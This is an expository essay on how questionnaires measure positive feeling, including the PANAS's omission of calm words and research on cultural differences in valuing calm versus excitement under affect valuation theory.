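Neither bodily signals nor brain scans can yet identify contentment, so researchers still have to ask people how they feel. Asking works only if the questions cover contentment. The most influential questionnaire on positive feeling lists ten positive words, and none of them means calm.

### The ten positive words of the PANAS

The Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS) asks people to rate how much they feel each of 20 emotion words, from 1 ("very slightly or not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), over a period the researcher chooses, such as right now or the past few weeks. The positive words are *interested*, *excited*, *strong*, *enthusiastic*, *proud*, *alert*, *inspired*, *determined*, *attentive* and *active*. The negative words include *distressed*, *scared*, *guilty* and *hostile*. Adding the ratings for each set of ten words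 gives a score between 10 and 50.

Researchers who compare quiet and activated feelings usually class all ten positive words as high-arousal. *Excited*, *enthusiastic*, *alert* and *active* describe activation directly. *Interested*, *attentive*, *determined* and *inspired* describe being caught up in something, while *proud* and *strong* describe how people see themselves. Several of these words have little to do with pleasure, since a driver who swerves to avoid a lorry is alert, attentive and active.

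The choice had a sound technical reason. Watson, Clark and Tellegen (1988), in *Development and Validation of Brief Measures of Positive and Negative Affect*, wanted two short scales that were reliable and almost independent of each other, which many earlier scales were not. They started with 60 words, three from each of 20 categories. A word qualified if its loading (roughly, the correlation between people's ratings of the word and the underlying dimension) was at least 0.40 on its own dimension and below 0.25 on the other. Twelve positive words qualified, but the team dropped *delighted* and *healthy* because they had relatively strong loadings on the negative dimension. The final scales were nearly independent, with correlations of only −0.12 to −0.23.

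On Russell's circle, though, the second rule excludes more than calm. If loadings followed his angles exactly, *excited* would load only 0.06 on negative affect and pass, while *happy* would load −0.60 and fail for being too far from distress. *Calm* would load −1.00, making it a nearly perfect sign of low negative affect. Watson and colleagues similarly described low negative affect as a state of calmness and serenity, but they put no calm words in the negative scale either.

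Suppose the woman from the Saturday example had filled in the PANAS three times, for how she felt at that moment.

| Word | Garden | Late goal | Near miss with the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interested | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Excited | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Strong | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Enthusiastic | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Proud | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Alert | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Inspired | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Determined | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Attentive | 2 | 5 | 5 |
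| Active | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| **Positive score** | **17** | **42** | **25** |
| **Negative score** | **10** | **13** | **35** |

The near miss gets a higher positive score than the garden. Watson and colleagues collected "right now" ratings from 660 people, mostly students. Their positive scores averaged 29.7, with a standard deviation of 7.9. If the scores followed a bell curve, the goal would rank above about 94 per cent of those people and the garden above about 5 per cent.

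Subtracting the negative score from the positive one helps with the near miss, which falls to −10, but the garden still gets only 7, while the average person gets about 15. The lowest possible negative score is 10 and the average was 14.8, so a perfectly calm person can gain only about five points over the average person from the negative scale. Someone who felt numb would also score 10 on that scale, because she would not be distressed or scared either.

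### Scales with words for calm

*The PANAS-X* (Watson and Clark, 1994) expanded the list to 60 words and added scores for 11 specific feelings. One is serenity, measured by *calm*, *relaxed* and *at ease*, according to the item list on Medical Data Models, an online library of medical forms. The woman might score 15 out of 15 for serenity in the garden and 4 at the match.

The longer form also clarifies what the original ten words measure. Only *excited* and *enthusiastic* are in the same group as *happy*, *joyful* and *cheerful*. Three others belong to a group for attentiveness and two to one for self-assurance. The general positive score still consists of the original ten, so a researcher who gives people all 60 words and reports only that score leaves out the serenity answers.

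The Types of Positive Affect Scale came out of the 2008 survey in which Paul Gilbert and his colleagues found three groups of pleasant feelings, and it scores each group separately. The relaxed words are *relaxed*, *peaceful*, *calm*, *tranquil*, *laid back* and *serene*, and the words for safety and contentment are *safe*, *content*, *secure* and *warm*. The third group covers activated feelings. This is probably the most useful of these scales for the garden and the match, because a high score on one group doesn't offset a low score on another.

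Other scales mainly measure calm feelings. The Peace of Mind Scale, which researchers in Taiwan developed with Barbara Fredrickson, measures how often people feel inner peace and harmony. PEACE, a contentment scale published in 2021, focuses on the sense of completeness. Used alone to measure happiness, such a scale would have the opposite fault to the PANAS, since the woman cheering a late goal would score near the bottom.

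Some general scales cover both calm and activated feelings. The World Health Organization's five-item well-being index has one statement about feeling calm and relaxed over the past two weeks and another about feeling active and vigorous, and they count equally. The Affect Valuation Index, which psychologists use to compare cultures, also covers both.

### Why researchers leave calm out

Some researchers have given reasons for leaving out calm. In a 2007 study of leadership and emotions at work, Bono and colleagues judged contentment and calm to be "of low relevance". In a 2015 study of mindfulness, Garland and colleagues dropped the statement "I feel relaxed" from their measure of positive affect because the answers did not group with those for high-arousal positive feelings. They also decided against scoring it separately. Their reason is odd, since some approaches to mindfulness aim at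 calm, and the difference between relaxation and excitement was a reason to measure relaxation on its own.

Most researchers give no reason for leaving calm out. McManus and colleagues suggest that many use the PANAS without realising what it omits, and they add some theoretical explanations. Psychologists who study one emotion at a time do investigate contentment and serenity, but they seldom describe them as low in arousal, so the findings are hard to connect. Others see positive feeling as a signal of progress towards a goal. This view does not easily explain why the woman in the garden feels good, because she isn't pursuing anything. McManus and colleagues also suspect that researchers in Western countries overlook calm partly because the people around them value it less.

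### What the omission costs

The 2024 review by McManus and colleagues found signs of a difference between quiet and activated pleasant feelings in 89 per cent of the comparisons it covered. That figure probably overstates how often the distinction matters, because the review included only published papers that already separated the two, and researchers who do this usually expect a difference.

Five years earlier, the same psychologists had measured more directly what questionnaires miss when they leave calm out. They ran two online surveys of American adults recruited through Mechanical Turk, with 207 people in the first and 184 in the second after excluding a few with unusual answers. Participants rated how much they had felt the ten positive PANAS words over the past week, along with *calm*, *content*, *peaceful*, *relaxed*, *safe* and *secure*, and answered questionnaires on their mental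 health and well-being.

The psychologists first used age, gender and the PANAS words to explain the variation in each outcome, then calculated how much more of it they could explain by adding the six quiet words. The table gives this increase and the standardised coefficients. Each coefficient estimates how many standard deviations the outcome differs by when one kind of feeling is one standard deviation higher and the other kind is held constant.

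| Outcome | Survey | PANAS words | Quiet words | Variance added by quiet words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | First | 0.30 | 0.42 | 9% |
| Feeling good | First | 0.43 | 0.53 | 15% |
| Feeling good | Second | 0.43 | 0.51 | 11% |
| Depression | First | −0.46 | −0.22 | 3% |
| Depression | Second | −0.37 | −0.36 | 5% |
| Mindfulness | Second | −0.01 | 0.30 | 4% |
| Anxiety | Second | 0.11 | −0.59 | 15% |
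| Stress | Second | 0.06 | −0.67 | 19% |

The PANAS words were no longer significantly linked to anxiety, stress or mindfulness once the quiet words were included in the analysis. The reverse happened with gratitude and a sense of meaning in life, where the quiet words added nothing significant. This makes the surveys more believable, because a general tendency to give cheerful answers would have favoured the quiet words on every outcome.

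The calculation also favoured the PANAS, because its words were entered first and everything the two sets had in common was attributed to them. Based on the published coefficients for life satisfaction, the PANAS words would have added only about 5 per cent if the quiet words had been entered first. Each set therefore measures something that the other does not.

Some of the added variance may be due to measurement error. Even if both sets of words measured the same good feeling, the second set would still add a little, because two imperfect measurements together are more accurate than one. Suppose the feeling correlates at 0.7 with an outcome and 15 per cent of the variation in each score is error. The first set would then explain about 42 per cent of the variation in the outcome, and the second would add about 3 per cent. Measurement error alone could therefore account for the 3 per cent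 gain for depression, but the gains of 9 to 19 per cent are too large to explain this way.

A questionnaire's choice of words can also determine whether a treatment appears to work. In 2017, Matos and colleagues found that training in compassion increased feelings of relaxation and of safety and contentment, but not activated feelings or positive PANAS scores. If they had used only the PANAS, they would have found no gain in positive feeling.

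### Security, life satisfaction and depression

Calm and excitement may also reflect different circumstances. Fors Connolly and Gärling (2025), in *Antecedents of valence-activation measures of emotional well-being*, surveyed a random sample of 901 Swedes aged 15 and over, using three measures of emotional well-being that combine valence and arousal differently. One, which apparently runs from tense unpleasant feelings to quiet pleasant ones, was linked more closely to people's security than to their success or opportunities. Another, which runs from quiet unpleasant feelings to activated pleasant ones, was linked most closely to opportunity. The third, with moderate arousal at both ends, was linked most closely to success. If this holds up, a government that tracked happiness with words for activated feelings would tend to notice when people gained opportunities but might not notice when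 they lost security.

*Jingle All the Way?* (Liu, Vittersø and colleagues, 2026, *Journal of Positive Psychology*) compared energised feelings with plainly pleasant ones in a much larger analysis, using nine waves of data from two national panels of 12,520 and 17,532 people. Its statistical model separates lasting differences between people from changes within one person, so it can test whether someone who feels better than usual at one wave is more satisfied with life than usual at the next. Both kinds of feeling predicted later life satisfaction, and life satisfaction predicted both in return, but the links were about twice as strong for pleasant feelings.

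This is good evidence that the PANAS misses part of what goes with a satisfying life, but it is not evidence about calm. *This specific type of positive emotion predicts life satisfaction* (Hedrih, 2026), a news report on the research, says the pleasant feelings came from statements in a depression questionnaire, such as "I am happy" and "I feel good". These describe pleasant feelings of roughly middling arousal, not calm, and they are close in meaning to being satisfied with life. The pleasant statements also came from the German panel and the PANAS from the Dutch one, so different age groups, survey intervals and questions about life satisfaction could all account for part of the gap.

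The same analysis found that energised feelings were more strongly linked to extraversion, while pleasant feelings were more strongly (and negatively) linked to neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset. Psychologists often report that extraverts have more positive affect, but Smillie et al. (2014) warn that this is ambiguous because psychologists disagree over whether calm counts as positive affect. Part of extraverts' apparent advantage may therefore come from scales that mostly use words for energised feelings.

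Yan and colleagues' research on depressive symptoms shows that it also matters which word for a quiet feeling a scale includes. The adults who kept diaries came from MIDUS, a long-running study of Americans in midlife. These are the standardised links between each feeling and later symptoms, with the other two feelings held constant.

| Feeling | Older Americans, four years later | MIDUS adults, next day | Students, next day |
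|---|---|---|---|
| Contentment | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.04 |
| Tranquillity | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.08 |
| Cheer | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.01 |

*Calm* was the word for tranquillity in the first two samples, and it did not predict later symptoms. The word for contentment was *content* among the older Americans and *satisfied* among the MIDUS adults. A questionnaire with *calm* as its only low-arousal word would have missed the link between contentment and later symptoms in both groups. But the differences between the feelings are less certain than they look in the table. If the estimates are treated as independent, contentment was the stronger predictor by about 2.5 standard errors in the MIDUS diary but by only 1.4 among the older Americans, and the usual threshold is about 2. Among the students, tranquillity came closest to predicting symptoms but was not significant (p = 0.08).

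Depressive symptoms did not predict later contentment in any of the samples, which makes it a little more likely that low contentment comes first. A third factor, such as poor sleep or trouble at work, could still lower contentment one day and raise symptoms the next.

### Calm as low anxiety

Defenders of the PANAS have a strong reply to much of this criticism. They argue that people who say they feel calm mostly mean that they are not anxious, which the negative scale already covers. Watson and colleagues noted that a standard anxiety questionnaire counts *calm*, *relaxed* and *content* as signs that anxiety is absent.

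The two online surveys cannot show whether calm is more than the absence of fear, because the psychologists left out the negative PANAS words. They argued that if calm were only the absence of fear, or a weaker form of enthusiasm, the quiet words would predict nothing beyond the activated ones. That argument works for weak enthusiasm but not for the absence of fear. If calm is low anxiety, it should predict anxiety and stress better than enthusiasm does, and those were the outcomes the quiet words predicted best. One statement in the stress questionnaire was "I found it hard to wind down", which is nearly the opposite of *relaxed*. *Safe* and *secure* are even closer to opposites of anxiety, and most versions of the circle do not include them among the quiet pleasant feelings.

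The negative scale may therefore recover some of what the positive scale misses. Replication Index's *Homo Hedonimus* (2022), an essay on sixty years of happiness research, argues that the choice of feeling words makes relatively little difference to how strongly feelings correlate with life satisfaction. This may be compatible with the twofold gap that Liu and colleagues found, because they compared two kinds of positive feeling. The essay is about the balance of positive and negative feelings, so calm can affect the result through lower negative scores.

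The reply is weaker as a claim about what calm is, because a person who is numb or in dreamless sleep has neither anxiety nor calm. The quiet words also added 11 to 15 per cent to the explanation of how good people had felt that week, a question that mentions neither calm nor anxiety, although relief from worry could account for part of this. A fair test would have the same people rate activated pleasure, distress and calm, and then check whether calm still predicted anything once distress was accounted for. If it didn't, researchers who use both halves of the PANAS would lose little by leaving calm out, but those who report only the positive half would still lose a good deal.

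Nearly all of these findings are also correlations between people's answers about themselves, and some people describe everything in their lives favourably. If this habit accounted for 20 per cent of the variation in each of two otherwise unrelated answers, the answers would correlate at 0.20. *Homo Hedonimus* treats such bias as a major influence on the link between feelings and life satisfaction, though errors specific to each rater have the opposite effect and can hide a real link. Asking a spouse or close friend to rate the same person would help separate people's feelings from their answering habits, although friends may well notice excitement more easily than contentment.

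## How much cultures differ in valuing calm and excitement

A 2025 re-analysis of data from 31,034 people found that European Americans want excitement somewhat more than East Asians do, but East Asians do not want calm more than European Americans do. For about twenty years, psychologists had thought that East Asians wanted calm and European Americans wanted excitement. If that is right, a happiness proxy based on arousal favours one culture's idea of a good life over another's. A questionnaire without words for calm does most harm to people who mainly want to feel calm.

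### Wanting a feeling and having it

The account comes from affect valuation theory, which the Stanford psychologist Jeanne Tsai developed with Brian Knutson and Helene Fung. They distinguish actual affect, how people say they feel, from ideal affect, how people say they would like to feel. The theory has three premises:

- Actual affect and ideal affect are different things, so knowing one tells us little about the other.
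- Culture shapes ideal affect more than actual affect, while temperament shapes actual affect more than ideal affect.
- People act, knowingly or not, to bring about the feelings they want, for example when they choose products, friends or leaders.

Tsai set out the theory at more length in *Ideal Affect* (2007), using American and East Asian cultures as her main example. She argues that American culture encourages people to influence others and change their surroundings to suit themselves, which takes action, and that excitement helps people act. East Asian cultures, in her account, encourage people to adjust to others and to their circumstances, and calm helps them do this by letting them pause and pay attention to what is around them. She therefore predicts that European Americans want high-arousal positive states more than East Asians do, and low-arousal positive states less.

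To test this, Tsai, Knutson and Fung wrote a questionnaire, the Affect Valuation Index, which lists words from all around the circle of feelings. People first rate how much they actually feel each one on average, or in a typical week, and then how much they would ideally like to feel it. Both ratings run from 1 ("never" or "not at all") to 5 ("all the time" or "an extreme amount").

Most later analyses average ratings of three high-arousal positive states (*excited*, *enthusiastic* and *elated*) into an excitement score, and ratings of three low-arousal positive states (*calm*, *peaceful* and *relaxed*) into a calm score. The questionnaire groups *content* and *satisfied* with *happy* as pleasant states of neutral arousal, so the calm score does not measure contentment.

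The rating scale also mixes how often people want a feeling with how strongly they want it. Someone who wants to be calm on most days and wildly excited a few times a year would probably give *calm* a 4 and *excited* a 2, although she might want those few exciting days very strongly.

### Scores relative to a person's own answers

People use rating scales differently. Some choose 1s and 5s, while others stay near the middle, and earlier research suggests that these habits vary between cultures. If European Americans gave more 5s to everything, they would appear to want every feeling more. Researchers often reduce this problem with ipsatized scores, which Park and colleagues also used:

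ipsatized score = (rating − the person's average rating) ÷ standard deviation of the person's ratings

Suppose the woman from the Saturday example and her brother each rate how much they would like to feel six states.

| | Excited | Happy | Calm | Sad | Dull | Nervous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her ratings | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Her ipsatized scores | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
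| His ratings | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| His ipsatized scores | 0.00 | 1.22 | 1.22 | −1.22 | −1.22 | 0.00 |

Both average 3, but her ratings are more spread out (a standard deviation of 2, against 0.82 for his). Her raw rating for calm is higher than his, but his ipsatized score is higher because calm stands out more among his answers.

Because each person's ipsatized scores average zero, they show which feelings she wants most but not how much she wants pleasant feelings overall. Changing one rating also changes the scores for all the others. If the brother decided that he disliked feeling sad and dull more than he had first said, and gave both a 1, his score for *calm* would fall from 1.22 to 1.07 and his score for *excited* would rise from 0 to 0.27, although he had not changed his mind about either. This matters when comparing European Americans with East Asians, because the two groups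 differ in how firmly they reject unpleasant feelings.

### The two studies of 2006

The first study in *Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* (Tsai, Knutson and Fung, 2006) compared European Americans with East Asian Americans. As the theory predicted, European Americans wanted excitement more and calm less than East Asian Americans did. European Americans also wanted excitement more than calm, while East Asian Americans wanted the two about equally.

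The second study compared European Americans, Chinese Americans and Hong Kong Chinese. The European Americans again wanted excitement more and calm less than the Hong Kong Chinese did. But the Chinese Americans wanted excitement as much as the European Americans did, and wanted calm more than either of the other groups. This doesn't fit a simple contrast between East and West, in which people raised in the United States should not want calm more than people in Hong Kong. The researchers suggested that immigrant parents might hold more traditional ideas than people in Hong Kong do.

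In both studies, the groups did not differ significantly in how much excitement and calm they reported feeling. This was the main evidence that culture shapes what people want to feel more than what they actually feel. The correlation between how much people felt a state and how much they wanted to feel it was at most 0.51.

The team also found that people whose actual feelings fell further short of their ideals had more symptoms of depression. These symptoms were linked mainly to a shortage of excitement among European Americans, a shortage of calm among Hong Kong Chinese, and both among Chinese Americans. If this is right, a measure of positive feeling that leaves out calm would miss the shortfall most closely linked to depression in Hong Kong.

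### Two decades of answers

Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation*, collected each participant's original answers instead of averaging published results. They searched for studies that used the Affect Valuation Index or a very similar measure, asked the researchers for their data, and appealed for unpublished data. They obtained 124 data sets from 88 reports, 18 of them unpublished. The data came from 31,034 people and were collected between January 2002 and February 2023.

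The team used individual answers, so it could score everyone on the same words. This also reduced the risk of bias from journals' preference for positive results, because many of the original studies had other purposes and never reported a comparison between cultures. The team did not preregister its analysis.

The data support the premise that actual and ideal affect differ. Across the whole sample, people's average rating on the five-point scale was 3.95 for how calm they wanted to feel and 3.06 for how calm they felt. For excitement, the averages were 3.54 and 2.76. The correlation between wanting and feeling was 0.44 for excitement and 0.28 for calm, so how calm people feel accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in how calm they want to be.

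The researchers compared 10,538 European Americans, 1,939 East Asian Americans and 8,321 East Asians, although not all of them rated every word. The table gives average ipsatized scores. The researchers adjusted the ideal scores for how people actually felt, and the actual scores for how people wanted to feel.

| | European Americans | East Asian Americans | East Asians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement, ideal | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
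| Calm, ideal | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| Excitement, actual | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Calm, actual | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

As in 2006, European Americans wanted excitement more than East Asians did, by a modest 0.32 standard deviations (d = 0.32). If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen European American would want excitement more than a randomly chosen East Asian about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference.

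The result for calm contradicts the 2006 studies. European Americans wanted calm slightly more than East Asians did (d = 0.15), while East Asian Americans did not differ significantly from European Americans.

All three groups also said they wanted calm more than excitement. European Americans valued excitement more than the other groups did, but their calm score was still 0.30 higher than their excitement score. That is twice the difference between their excitement score and that of East Asians. So a happiness proxy that rewards activation does not simply favour American ideals over East Asian ones.

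### Which words make the difference

The *Supplemental Materials for A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* give average ipsatized ideal scores for individual words, not adjusted for actual feelings.

| Word | European Americans | East Asians | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excited | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Enthusiastic | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| Elated | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
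| Calm | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Peaceful | 1.03 | 1.05 | −0.02 |
| Relaxed | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Content | 1.15 | 1.06 | 0.09 |

The word *excited* accounts for more than 60 per cent of the difference in the excitement score. The whole difference in the calm score comes from the word *calm*, since the two groups rated *peaceful* and *relaxed* almost identically. If the cultures differed in how much they wanted quiet pleasant feelings in general, their ratings of all three words should differ. More likely, *calm* and its translations mean slightly different things. The same may be partly true of *excited*, although the groups' ratings of *enthusiastic* and *elated* differ in the same direction.

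The finding that everyone prefers calm also depends partly on the choice of words. European Americans wanted to feel *enthusiastic* about as much as *calm* (0.89 and 0.88), and East Asians wanted to feel *enthusiastic* slightly more than *calm* (0.79 and 0.75). The excitement score is lower mainly because fewer people want to feel *excited* or *elated* most of the time. A scale that compared only *enthusiastic* with *calm* would have found almost no preference.

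Of the seven feelings, people in both groups most wanted to feel *content*. For someone choosing a happiness proxy, this may be more useful than the contrast between cultures, because bodily signals have so far failed to identify contentment.

### Wanting and feeling, compared again

Tsai and colleagues conclude that cultures differ more in what people want to feel (ideal affect) than in what they do feel (actual affect). For excitement and calm, the three groups differed by an average of 0.18 standard deviations in ideal affect and 0.06 in actual affect. For unpleasant, quiet feelings such as dullness and sleepiness, European Americans and East Asians differed by 0.51 in ideal affect and 0.18 in actual affect.

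That 0.51 is the largest difference between European Americans and East Asians among the feelings the team focused on. Both groups mostly rejected dull feelings, but East Asians rejected them less firmly, rating them 1.77 on the five-point scale, compared with 1.39 for European Americans. East Asians' ideals also had a smaller gap between pleasant and unpleasant feelings in general (d = 0.48). An optimizer that tried to remove every dull or sad hour from people's lives would therefore suit European American ideals better, even if it treated calm and excitement fairly.

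One reason to be cautious about the claim that culture mainly affects what people want is the way the team adjusted the scores. They compared how excited people actually felt after removing whatever their ideal scores could explain. Since actual and ideal scores are correlated, this also removes part of any real difference in feeling. Without the adjustment, the gap between European Americans and East Asians in felt excitement rises from 0.08 to 0.24, which is much closer to the 0.39 gap in wanted excitement.

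The other reason is that the pattern reverses for *happy*, *content* and *satisfied*, the words closest to what most people mean by happiness and contentment. Even with the adjustment, European Americans and East Asians differed more in how much they said they felt these states (d = 0.37) than in how much they wanted to feel them (d = 0.20). The premise may hold for excitement but not for every pleasant feeling.

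### How firm the result for calm is

The size of the gap in ideal calm depends a good deal on the analysis, while the gap in excitement hardly changes. Positive numbers in the table mean that European Americans scored higher than East Asians.

| Analysis | Excitement (d) | Calm (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Also adjusted for year, age and gender | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Not adjusted for actual feelings | 0.39 | 0.11 (not significant) |
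| Raw ratings instead of ipsatized scores | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Data from Tsai's team only | 0.32 | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Data from other teams only | 0.35 | 0.29 |

None of these analyses supports the theory's prediction that East Asians want calm more than European Americans do. The two groups seem to want calm about equally, though European Americans may want it slightly more.

In studies that Tsai co-authored, which supplied half the people in the cultural comparison, the two groups did not differ significantly, but in other teams' studies European Americans scored clearly higher. Tsai's team usually recruits people by stricter cultural criteria, such as where they and their parents grew up, while other teams often record only a racial or ethnic label. Across all the data, researchers had applied cultural criteria to about 44 per cent of the European Americans and classified the rest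 by a label such as "White". These criteria do not obviously explain the difference between teams, because a looser definition should blur a cultural difference, and here the looser data show a larger one. The teams may also have differed in the kinds of people they studied or when they studied them.

### A rising wish for calm

Tsai and colleagues think the reversal happened because European Americans have come to want calm more. European Americans' raw ideal calm score rose by 0.009 points a year (95 per cent confidence interval 0.001 to 0.017), or about 0.18 points over twenty years on a five-point scale. Ideal calm did not change significantly among East Asians or East Asian Americans, and ideal excitement did not change in any group.

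The team had predicted this rise before testing it, after noticing higher scores in the second 2006 study than in the first, which took place before the attacks of 11 September 2001. But the test of whether the trend differed between the three groups just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053), and ideal calm also rose slightly among East Asians, by an estimated 0.004 points a year. Ideal calm probably rose among European Americans, but the evidence doesn't show that it rose faster than in the other groups.

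The trend also looks too small to explain the reversal by itself. European Americans in the data took part in about 2015 on average, and their raw ideal calm ratings were 0.22 points higher than those of East Asians. Carrying the trend back to 2002, when the data begin, lowers their score by about 0.12 points. On this rough calculation, European Americans would already have wanted calm at least as much as East Asians did in 2002. The 2006 result may therefore have depended partly on who took part in those two studies.

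Tsai and colleagues list several possible causes of the rise, including financial crises, gun violence, political polarisation, social media and the spread of meditation. They also found that European Americans reported less calm and excitement over the same years, and more fear and other tense, unpleasant feelings. People may want calm more because they have less of it. If so, ideal affect is partly a response to circumstances, and a country's average score doesn't reflect a fixed cultural taste. But these comparisons involve different people in different years, and nobody has followed the same people to see whether their ideals changed as their lives became more stressful.

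### Japan and South Korea

The four East Asian groups differ from one another more than East Asians as a whole differ from European Americans.

| Ideal score | Japanese | Chinese | Taiwanese | South Koreans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Calm | 1.01 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 0.80 |

South Koreans wanted excitement much more than Japanese people did (d = 0.85), so a randomly chosen South Korean would want it more than a randomly chosen Japanese person about 73 per cent of the time. The South Korean average is close to the European American average of 0.68, though the two come from separate analyses.

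Tsai and colleagues predicted that South Koreans would value excitement most, partly because more of them are Christian and partly because of the large American military presence. South Koreans scored significantly higher than Japanese and Chinese people, but not significantly higher than Taiwanese people. The prediction was roughly right, but the study did not test either explanation.

The result for calm in South Korea is much less certain. The South Korean average was the lowest of the four, but its confidence interval runs from 0.45 to 1.16, which includes every other group's average. Only 607 of the 8,321 East Asians were Korean. Taiwanese and Japanese people both wanted calm more than Chinese people did, by about 0.2 standard deviations.

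The comparison between East and West therefore depends on which East Asians are sampled. A little over half of the East Asians in the data were Chinese, and most of those were from Hong Kong. The gap in excitement would have been nearly three times as wide if the sample had been mostly Japanese, and might have almost disappeared if it had been mostly South Korean. An AI system or a government that decided how much weight to give excitement based on whether someone was East Asian would misjudge many people in Japan and South Korea.

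### Class, age and gender

Differences within cultures can be as large as those between them, and age is the clearest example. In all three groups, older people rated their desire for excitement lower, by about 0.006 points on the five-point scale for each year of age. A 70-year-old would score about 0.3 points below a 20-year-old, roughly the same as the raw gap between European Americans and East Asians.

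Ideal calm was unrelated to age among European Americans, while older East Asians and East Asian Americans wanted calm slightly less than younger ones did. Older people in all three groups also rejected quiet unpleasant feelings less firmly. Since each person answered at only one age, these patterns could reflect differences between generations rather than the effects of aging. Tsai and colleagues point out that today's young adults report more anxiety and stress than young adults did decades ago.

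People who placed themselves in a lower social class wanted calm more. Ideal calm was 0.037 points higher with each step down a five-step class scale, a difference of about 0.15 between the top and the bottom. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that people with less money depend more on others and so value adjusting to them. They also offer a simpler explanation, that people with less money are more tired and stressed. They had also predicted that richer people would want excitement more, by analogy with individualist cultures, but class and ideal excitement were unrelated. This weakens the idea that people want excitement because they value influence over others. However, only about a quarter of the people in the full data set reported their class, and many of those studied were students, whose class varies less than that of the general population.

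Women wanted calm more than men did in all three groups. The gap was 0.06 on the ipsatized scale, the same size as the gap between European Americans and East Asians. The difference for excitement varied by group. European American women and men did not differ, East Asian women wanted excitement slightly more than East Asian men did, and East Asian American women wanted it slightly less than East Asian American men did.

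These differences are all small, and age, class, gender and country together would still predict a person's ideals poorly. The differences matter more when a measure is applied to millions of people, because a happiness score that leaves out calm would tend to undervalue what women and poorer people in any culture say they want.

### Whether the scores mean the same thing everywhere

Comparing averages between cultures is fair only if people who want a feeling equally also give it the same rating. Tsai and colleagues tested this with a statistical model of how the three words in each score relate to one another. Nearly all the raw scores passed a weaker test of whether each word reflects the underlying feeling to the same degree in each group. But only five of the 16 scores (eight kinds of feeling, each actual and ideal) passed the stricter test that a fair comparison of averages requires.

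The team attributes the failures to cultural habits in using rating scales and relies on ipsatized scores to remove their effects. This is reasonable for general habits, such as avoiding 5s, but it cannot correct a problem with a particular word. If the Chinese or Japanese word for *excited* sounds a little childish or agitated, people will rate it lower, and adjusting for their other answers will not reveal the problem. Researchers have translated the questionnaire into at least 12 languages, and some words caused trouble even before translation. They sometimes dropped *euphoric* because many participants didn't know what it meant.

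Ipsatizing may also introduce problems. After the adjustment, the ideal excitement score, which underlies the best-supported difference between cultures, no longer passed even the weaker test by the team's own criterion. The raw ratings show a similar gap (d = 0.38), but people's habits in using rating scales could distort them. Since both methods show the gap in ideal excitement, it is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

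The participants were not typical of their countries either. About 61 per cent belonged to university samples, and the average age was 26. Just over half the data came from the United States, a quarter from East Asia and less than 4 per cent from Latin America. The only African participants were 208 people in Ghana. Researchers did not supply data for 35 eligible reports, although eight of these re-examined data that the team already had.

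### Beyond the United States and East Asia

The original theory links excitement to individualism and calm to a concern for fitting in with others. Mexico is a useful test because psychologists usually describe both Mexican and East Asian cultures as collectivist. Ruby and colleagues compared the two in 2012 and reported that Mexicans leaned towards excitement and East Asians towards calm, which suggests that collectivism alone does not make people want calm. The 2025 meta-analysis could not check this because it did not compare averages for countries with only a few hundred participants, and Mexico had 193.

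The Gallup World Poll has much wider coverage but relies on a single question. In 2020, its interviewers asked people in more than 100 countries whether they would rather live an exciting life or a calm life. The World Happiness Report's 2022 chapter on balance and harmony found that most people in nearly every country chose the calm life, and that people in Eastern countries were no more likely to choose it than people elsewhere. Both findings agree with the meta-analysis, but they come from surveys of the general population rather than mostly students.

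But unlike the Affect Valuation Index, which has people rate feelings, the question forces them to choose between two kinds of life. Their answers therefore cannot distinguish someone who dislikes excitement from someone who wants plenty of it but slightly prefers calm. The word "calm" may also mean different things to different people. A woman with a safe home may choose it because she wants quiet afternoons, while a woman living near a war may choose it because she wants the shelling to end.

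## Where affective ideals come from and what they change in daily life

According to affect valuation theory, people learn to prefer calm or excitement from the culture around them, including its books, its religions and the ways it expects people to treat one another. Jeanne Tsai and her colleagues have tested this with preschoolers, students and people learning to meditate, and have also studied how such ideals affect the people who hold them. If the theory is right, a happiness measure that uses people's ideals as its target depends partly on what others have taught them.

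### Storybooks in Taiwan and the United States

In *Learning What Feelings to Desire*, Tsai, Louie and colleagues (2007) first studied 106 preschoolers (34 European American, 33 Asian American and 39 Taiwanese), who were too young to use a rating scale. Each child looked at two faces that were identical except that one had a bigger smile, and said which they would rather be and which was happier. Then each child heard about two friends who enjoy the same things differently, and said which friend they were more like. In the swimming pool, for example, one friend jumps and splashes while the other floats on an inner tube.

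European American children identified with the more excited friend more often than Taiwanese children did (d = 0.63). Most children in both groups thought the bigger, more excited smile was happier, about 93 per cent of the European Americans and about 60 per cent of the Taiwanese. The researchers had not expected this of the Taiwanese children. These figures exclude children who could not say which smile was excited and which was calm, 21 per cent of the European Americans and 28 per cent of the Taiwanese.

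The researchers then looked for the same difference in books. They took 20 bestselling storybooks from each country, half from early 2005 and half from November, and coded 2,610 faces. They counted a face as excited if it had open eyes and an open-mouthed smile, and as calm if it had closed eyes and a closed-mouth smile.

| Average share per book (per cent) | American bestsellers | Taiwanese bestsellers |
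|---|---|---|
| Faces with the corners of the mouth turned up | 42.3 | 41.4 |
| Excited faces | 7.3 | 5.9 |
| Calm faces | 2.9 | 11.4 |
| Very active characters (such as running) | 8 | 2 |
| Quiet characters (such as sitting) | 59 | 70 |

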